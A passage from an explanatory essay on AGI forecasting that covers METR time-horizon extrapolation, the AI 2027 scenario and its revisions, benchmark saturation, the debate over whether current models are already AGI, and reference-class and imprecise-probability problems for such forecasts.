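A constant gap would change the forecast surprisingly little. Even a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace and just under three years at the old one. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than METR's, and the error in a forecast that uses METR's doubling time will grow with each year it covers.

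### What level counts as AGI

The formula also needs a target horizon. Kwa and colleagues used one month, partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts given a month per task would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. No finite target is obviously right because, as they note, a true AGI might be at least as capable as people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite.

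Human completion times are the only available standard for calibrating AI performance, and they depend on how well the person knows the project. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to longer work, a 40-hour horizon based on contractors' times would correspond to two to eight hours for someone who knew the project. The ratio probably shrinks on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn, but nobody has measured it on them.

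In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR set each task's length from the times of the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise AI's time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

Some forecasters use the trend without naming a required horizon. Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance of this by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He uses METR's graph to argue that AI could pass human level near the early end of that range, but allows that progress could stall or that AI could lack something the graph does not measure. His range is far wider than the one in the table above because the formula covers only uncertainty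 about its inputs.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast based on such trends is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates coding, then AI research, and develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted to work through a specific story, even though any specific story is unlikely. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Two versions of the underlying model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 2030, because he thought the model might be wrong.

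The model extrapolated time horizons but, like Roodman's curve for economic output, made each doubling faster than the last. A good argument for this is that steady exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so if AGI has one, growth has to speed up at some point. But this assumption determines much of the forecast, which then depends little on data about what AI can currently do. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 40 months in total. Starting from 8 hours, AI reaches a 2,000-hour horizon in 23 months. Starting from 8 *seconds*, it gets there in 35 months, only a year later. With a constant four-month doubling time, the lower starting point would cause a delay of almost four years.

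The early results were below the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A LessWrong user replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the curve reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. The user was right, since even the longest 50% horizon was only about five hours in January 2026.

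In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% figure averages very different measures. By their estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue was at 80% and later overtook the forecast.

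After correcting the original model, Lifland moved his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything from 2031 to 2033, and then to 2035 in November 2025. The group then built a new model that estimates how much computation an "Automated Coder" needs. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The new model still used time horizons to set that requirement, and in April 2026 the group cut the required horizon from three years to one. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports this change and Kokotajlo's new date. Lifland's dates come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

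| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, still gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

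By then the group had moved away from time horizons, because it could not tell what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August it preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The November change rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. That would put the measure that had lagged far behind the scenario five months ahead of it.

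Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check how strongly it supports a factor of two. Under the August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was also below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Filtering this way is reasonable if the model is basically sound, but such an unlikely speed-up is also a sign that the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining futures are a poor guide. The case for an early date doesn't depend on the filtered model alone, because the group's simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028. However, most of those extrapolations extend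 a speed-up that has lasted about a year.

### Two benchmarks that filled up

Extrapolation is easier to test on individual benchmarks, which produce results within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Progress took slightly longer on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

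Neither test had a trend to extend when it was new. A forecaster who took the low scores to mean that success was many years away would have been badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so checking how long earlier benchmarks had lasted would have produced a better forecast. Such a check is an ordinary outside view, with many past benchmarks to draw on.

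Steady improvement in ability can produce little visible change at first and then a rapid rise like this one. In METR's formula with β equal to 1, a model whose horizon is a sixteenth of a task's length has a 6% chance of completing it. After four doublings of the horizon the chance is 50%, and after eight it is 94%. But at 3.6 months per doubling, eight doublings would take 29 months, about twice as long as FrontierMath lasted. Either AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software, or the problems were so similar in difficulty that most of them became solvable at about the same time.

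Low starting scores can also exaggerate how far AI has come. Kwa and colleagues note that designers often select questions because current models fail them, so scores on a new test may start near zero even if models are close to solving it. In the two ARC-AGI-3 results, the same model scored almost 30 points higher with a different setup, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count the model alone or the model with the best tools anyone has built for it.

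Fast saturation is good evidence that the tested abilities were closer than they looked, and it should make people wary of predicting that AI will not pass a particular test for decades. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that no test covers. Models can rank differently even on closely related skills. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics in Epoch AI's combined scores but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch AI also gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two with the highest combined benchmark scores.

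## Whether today's AI is a second example of general intelligence

All the methods described so far assume that there is only one known example of general intelligence and that nobody has built one. Some researchers and company leaders now dispute both assumptions. If they are right, today's AI is a second example, and forecasters can for the first time study a completed project to build general intelligence.

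Some people doubted that human intelligence is unique before the latest models appeared. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) finds that chatbots appear to satisfy traditional notions of intelligence. It leaves open whether human minds have some special ingredient that allowed people to invent quantum mechanics.

### The argument in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published an invited Comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Their fields are philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They conclude that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are already AGI by reasonable standards.

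They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In an account for the University of California, Johnson explains that they look for ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance within each (depth). They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond any person's.

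Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual people to be human. The second level is expert performance, which includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think AI has reached the first two levels, and that the third is too much to require because so few people reach it.

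Chen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp test for general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that clear cases don't need one: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

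Whether today's AI counts as a second example of general intelligence depends largely on whether it is compared with an individual or a workforce. Nobody practises every profession, so it would be unfair to deny that a machine is intelligent because it can't do so either. But forecasters usually want to know when machines could replace people across the workforce, which has a specialist for every job.

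### Whether behaviour is enough

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas engineers built language models to predict text, and that mechanism is enough to explain their answers.

This proves too little, because knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't explain how it finds a proof, just as knowing that natural selection favours reproduction doesn't explain how a brain does physics. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Comment, says that the builders themselves don't understand why they succeeded. Vannacci would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any computer could pass that test,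 and people might fail it too if neuroscience fully explained the brain.

A better argument, from the philosopher Tim Maudlin in the comments on Daily Nous, is that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. Maudlin compares the problem to recognising fruit in a grocery, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making imitations. How a thing came about is relevant evidence, and language models came about by imitating human writing. This is a good reason to distrust a Turing test, but it has less force against a new mathematical result, because there was no human answer to imitate.

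Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that high test scores don't establish this. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. It also cites medical research in which models became unstable after minor changes to the cases and stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, which suggests they weren't relying on those inputs.

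### What AI had done by December 2026

The claims intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's hardware.

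The best evidence for such claims comes from mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted AI's proofs of some problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because a few of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a known estimate, was both famous and difficult. It had been open since 1859 and had outlasted two problems that Hilbert had expected to take longer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

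Alpöge contributed a good deal. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that this model was stronger than Astra, which only helped to formalise and verify the result. Anyone listing AI's achievements as proof of generality should therefore check that one system is capable of all of them.

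AI had also become useful in research. As one sign of this, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra could work for days on tasks that combined several kinds of job. In unfamiliar test environments, Astra invented its own notation and was more efficient than the median person.

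### What it still lacked

The same article reports that Astra discarded its notation after each task, so it could not build on what it had worked out. It could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if people needed 80%. That is a tenfold drop, compared with four- to sixfold for the earlier models METR tested. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months and fell behind on the rent. New shops often lose money, but the AI also approved staff leave without question, when a competent manager would have checked the rota first.

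Learning is probably the most serious gap. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little new data. The StarCraft program AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. That is more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional would have even after playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results then levelled off because it did not learn from its opponents, who were learning how to beat it.

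Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who reached it in a year. This holds for a finished skill, but not for a job that keeps changing, where a worker has to go on learning from a handful of examples. The proofs of 2026 refute Bouchard's claim, made in November 2025, that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. But they don't show that models learn from experience as people do.

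If AGI means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, these gaps count against today's models. Learning a job over several months is a cognitive task, and most people can do it. Someone who instead compares AI with one person's performance on a fixed set of problems can reasonably conclude the opposite.

### Uneven abilities and the edge of a cloud

Some researchers think the dispute can't be settled. They argue that AI can program at an expert level and still fail at elementary physical reasoning, so there is no single scale for measuring its ability and no agreed way to combine its performance across domains. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition of AGI can still be coherent despite this unevenness. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of human experts, it arrives when the weakest ability reaches that level.

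They concede that progress towards this target is hard to interpret. A system that beats people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on whether the abilities it lacks need only a little more training data or an idea that nobody has had.

An average score can hide a missing ability. Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. It gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. If the domains count equally, a system that was perfect in nine but had no long-term memory would score 90%. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten varied tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. This test is easier to check than "all tasks", but a system could pass it while lacking two abilities that might matter a great deal.

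RAND's answer saves the definition by requiring expert-level performance on every task, which no person achieves. An AI could be more capable than any individual for years without meeting that standard. Two people could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability. The first large language models were general but not very good, while a calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, tells Musser that AGI came with language, because one can ask a language model to do almost anything.

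| Who | Standard | When AGI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability through language | With large language models |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual's | By February 2026 |
| Brockman | None given | September 2026, in his personal view |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Reliable competence in new situations | Not yet |

The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. From far below, hikers can sensibly talk about entering the cloud and prepare for poor visibility. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and they can't say at which step they entered. When they later come out above the cloud, which represents reaching superintelligence, they all agree that they have passed through it. Ord would set the bar for AGI a bit higher than Chen and colleagues do, but he agrees that it is already debatable whether we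 have reached AGI.

This is why vagueness has become a bigger problem for forecasters. In 2020, someone forecasting AGI for 2050 could mostly ignore the fact that people might disagree by five years about when it had arrived. For someone choosing between 2027 and 2030, five years is longer than the gap between the two forecasts. The comparison also answers an argument in 虎嗅网 that the continuing dispute proves AGI has not arrived, since hikers can be some way into a cloud and still argue about whether they are in it.

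Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that AGI had been achieved, as 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) explains. In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with a fixed end date of 2030.

### What a built example would show

If people come to agree that some AI, whether a current model or a later one, is generally intelligent, it would count as the first general intelligence anyone has built. The evolutionary argument would then no longer depend on the assumption that engineers can match what natural selection did.

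If today's AI counts as a second example, it would also avoid the selection effect that makes human intelligence hard to interpret as evidence, because people would have been here to ask about AGI whether or not AI research succeeded. The failures are also better documented than in the human case, since AI research has about 70 years of recorded attempts.

Even if today's AI were generally intelligent, it would not be a second independent case. Suppose a puzzle is either easy, so that 90% of people who try it succeed, or hard, so that 10% do. You think the two are equally likely. When one person solves it, the odds that it is easy become 9 to 1, or 90%. If a second person solves it without help, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. Now suppose the second person had read the first one's notes, and that with the notes 95% of people succeed if the puzzle is easy and 80% if it is hard. The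 second success then multiplies the odds by only 95/80, giving about 10.7 to 1, or 91%, which is barely higher than the 90% after the first success.

If language models achieved general intelligence, they would show that a machine can acquire it from the writing of a species that already has it, which could be far easier than developing it from nothing. This would not be evidence of how often intelligence evolves on other planets. Claude, GPT and Gemini also would not count as three separate examples, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text.

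How much AI's reliance on human writing matters depends on the question. It matters less to engineers building the next system, because they will have human writing to train it on too. It matters more to anyone who wants to know how far AI can go beyond what people have written down. AI can help people go further, at least in fields where a computer can check each step.

Agreement on which system was the first AGI would not settle when full automation or an economic transformation will occur. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years as evidence that AGI has not arrived. But a system could meet Chen and colleagues' standard for AGI and have no more effect than that, since they don't require it to be cheap, reliable or widely used.

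Even if today's AI counted as a second example of general intelligence, the date of AI far beyond human ability would remain uncertain. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there. Yet neither evolution nor engineering has produced a mind far above that level in every field, so a forecaster would have two related examples of human-level intelligence but none of superintelligence.

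## Whether such forecasts are hopeless or only uncertain

The methods described so far give median dates for AGI, or for milestones close to it, that range from 2027 to 2395. A spread that wide might mean that the date is very hard to predict, or that the estimates contain no information about it. The most thorough case for the second view concerns a different forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, argue that nobody can estimate the chance of AI causing human extinction well enough to guide a government.

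Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is political as well as scientific. Readers can ignore published odds on a horse race, but a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. If the restriction depends on a probability, the forecaster has to supply part of that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and think they may help companies.

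### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic. One is induction from past cases, which is what insurers do. The choice of reference class hardly matters for a coin toss, but it matters more for political events such as a country leaving the euro, which one could class as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They think the problem is much greater for extinction caused by AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions and to the Industrial Revolution, but neither involved anyone building a superintelligence or losing control of one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between these cases is "a matter of degree, not kind".

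They suppose that insurers' risk estimates might vary by 20% or so with the choice of data. This is a little generous to insurers, because the four correct crash rates in the first section differed by a factor of almost four.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. They give one example of a weak attempt, the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a brain.

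Some critics argue that forecasts about advanced AI rest on personal judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, an eightfold difference. The gap between the more worried specialists and the less worried superforecasters was at least a hundredfold. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament.

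A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate such small probabilities, because someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better.

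### From extinction to arrival dates

The difficulty with tiny probabilities mostly doesn't apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because few people think the chance of AGI by 2050 is tiny. In the same tournament, the AI specialists' probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 was only about twice the superforecasters'. A track record of a few dozen questions will usually reveal an error of this size, such as when events that someone calls 50% likely happen only a quarter of the time. Forecasts for the near future are more like the extinction estimates, since the specialists' probability for 2030 was nine times the superforecasters'.

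People would also probably still be alive to score the forecasts after AGI arrives, and AI passes measurable milestones before then. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting these milestones. They think someone who predicted earlier ones well is more likely to predict later ones well, because milestones are neither unique nor rare.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of AGI dates because nobody agrees what would count as AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't believe we can even predict from examination results whether AI will replace workers. The clearer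 forecasters make the question, the less the answer has to do with what people wanted to know. Asking about several narrower milestones reduces this problem, but someone still has to judge what those milestones imply.

Their objection about theory applies in full, because there is no theory of how much computation or what time horizon AGI needs, and the estimates in earlier sections rely on judgement for both. Their objection about induction applies only in part, because Davidson did find past cases, though he could count the ones most like AGI least reliably.

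### A problem for drivers too

If AGI forecasts were worthless merely because AGI has no single correct reference class, most other probabilities would be worthless too. People usually associate the reference-class problem with frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that rival views have versions of it as well.

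On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and the forecaster has to decide which features belong to the set-up. Subjectivists say that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent, then 1% and 90% are equally acceptable probabilities for AGI by 2036. If they also require beliefs to fit the statistics, they have to specify which statistics to use.

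Hájek separates the metaphysical problem of whether a single event has one true probability, given that it belongs to many classes, from the epistemic problem of which class a person should use. His answer to the metaphysical problem is that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. Suppose John Smith is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. There is one probability that he will live to 61 given that description and a different one given another, but he need not have a probability that is independent of any description. Similarly, AGI by 2036 could have one probability given that AGI is a research goal with 70 years of failure behind it, and another given how fast the largest training runs are growing.

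AGI is therefore not a special case in principle, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it is. The epistemic problem remains, and how difficult it is matters a great deal.

### Two classes, ten times apart

In Davidson's 2021 calculations, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 1.5% when he treated calendar years as trials and used a low first-trial probability, and 15% when he treated growth in computation as trials and used a central one. Suppose a government is considering a precaution that costs 1 unit and is worth 20 if AGI arrives by 2036. The precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 5%, so it is justified on the second estimate but not on the first. Hájek's conditional probabilities don't help the government choose between the estimates, because AGI belongs to both reference classes.

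Höltgen goes further than Hájek and writes that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". On Höltgen's account, people make probabilistic forecasts to predict how many events in some set will happen. A group of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, as when it rains on six of ten days that were each given a 60% chance of rain. Forecasts from different reference classes may be calibrated on different sets of events, so forecasters should choose a class whose forecasts are likely to be calibrated on the set that matters for their purpose.

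In Höltgen's main example, a person decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit, and being caught in the rain without it is a loss of 3, so the person should take it when the chance of rain is above 25%. To know how well this policy will work overall, the person needs forecasts that add up to the actual number of wet days, both across the days above 25% and across the days below it. The forecasts can still be wrong about which days in each group are wet.

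This works well for the car insurer, which needs to predict the total number of claims. Suppose it covers 100,000 women aged 16–19 who each drive 10,000 miles a year. The rate for their age and sex implies 33 involvements in fatal crashes, while the rate for all women implies 13. One year of claims would give it a good idea of which rate to use. The insurer doesn't need to know the probability for any particular customer, and probably can't. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, making many predictions at once eases the problem, but statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case.

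The government is in the same position with AGI as the individual driver. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, that will favour the 1.5% estimate over the 15% one by a factor of only about 1.16. If AGI has arrived, that will favour the 15% estimate by a factor of ten, but it will be too late to take the precaution.

Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibrated forecasts for a few very high-stakes decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer. A method's good record elsewhere is still some reason to trust it on a single case, and Höltgen gives a formula that indicates how much. Suppose that a method's probabilities are too high by 20 percentage points on average. At most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 forecasts would make it look accurate to within 5 points. With 500 forecasts, the share is at most 0.4%. For the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the upper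 limit is 65%. The real share could be much lower, but the formula can't rule out one that high. The formula also assumes that the test questions and the question about AGI come from the same population, so using it still requires choosing a reference class.

So neither reply settles whether the government should use 1.5% or 15%, but the disagreement matters only for some decisions. If the precaution were worth 200 units instead of 20, it would be justified at any probability above 0.5%, and therefore under both estimates. If it were worth 5, it would be justified under neither. A government that can't narrow the range can still act with some confidence when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

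### Using a range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians build this idea into how they represent belief, using a set of probability distributions, called an imprecise probability, in place of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of how confident someone should be that the average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If the answer is 0.75, it is hard to say why it should not be 0.75001 or 0.7497. For AGI, the set might contain every prior that puts the probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 15%.

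This is different from averaging the priors, as Davidson did when he combined his into 8%. His reviewer Joe Halpern criticised that step for hiding how little was known. This is also different from having a single wide distribution over years, which still gives an exact probability for AGI by 2036.

Using a set of probabilities instead of an exact one makes it harder to choose between options. With a single distribution, a person can calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest, but each member of a set gives a different expected value. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing in this situation. Suppose that a government has the three options below and that its set of probabilities runs from 1.5% to 15%.

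| Option | Cost | Benefit if AGI arrives by 2036 | Expected value at 1.5% | Expected value at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial programme | 3 | 30 | −2.55 | 1.5 |
| Full programme | 8 | 100 | −6.5 | 7 |

A cautious rule called Γ-maximin picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, so the government waits. The optimistic rule, Γ-maximax, picks the option with the highest maximum expected value, which is the full programme. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Waiting is best at probabilities below 8% and the full programme is best above that, so the rule permits both but excludes the partial programme, which is never best.

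Maximality is more permissive. Under this rule, you prefer A to B only if A does better "with respect to every distribution", in the words of *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a discussion post that treats maximality as a natural extension of expected value. None of the three options beats another at every probability from 1.5% to 15%, so maximality permits all three.

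The result changes if the government finds a cheaper option. Suppose a small team to test AI systems costs 0.1 and is worth 10 if AGI arrives by 2036. Its expected value is 0.05 at the bottom of the range and 1.4 at the top, so it beats waiting at every probability in the set. Maximality now rules out waiting, and even Γ-maximin selects the team. The government can therefore reject waiting without settling the tenfold disagreement, although it still can't say whether the full programme would be better than the team.

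The philosopher Adam Elga has an objection to sets of probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for AGI by 2050 runs from 20% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't. Another wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so maximality lets the person refuse both when they come one after the other. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The person could avoid this by treating the two bets as one decision, since accepting both is better than refusing both at every probability. Elga considered additional rules and found none appealing.

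Someone who can't justify 8% may find it just as hard to justify 1.5% and 15% as the bounds of the set. If the set were much wider, the testing team would no longer be better than waiting at every probability in it. Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities in a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, applied them to climate policy and reached largely negative conclusions. Still, the approach is useful for AGI because it shows which choices depend on the disputed number.

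### Which signals to trust

In their study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position without the mathematics. They give specific dates little weight because there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against. They still treat some kinds of evidence about AGI as better than others, and they rank the signals that people commonly cite.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
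|---|---|---|
| Trends in computation | High | AGI needs computation, but computation may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Continued gains from larger training runs | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in the inputs move the result |
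| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. A trend in computation could be perfectly steady, and we still wouldn't know how much computation AGI requires. The high rating for the movement of forecasts seems generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them watch the same product launches and read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

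They also point out that a forecast can change what it predicts. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on computer chips. The semiconductor industry then adopted it as a plan, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI is close can likewise attract money and researchers who bring it closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. This makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret, since a prediction of an early date may come true partly because people believed it.

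A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that a risk may be low only because people are expected to act on it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth and people were certain to deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect it. Forecasters can avoid this problem with asteroids by estimating the risk if people did nothing. They can't do this with AI, which exists only because people build it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts instead, such as how the expected date would change under a different level of investment or a different policy. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event alone whether a given action would make it more or less likely.

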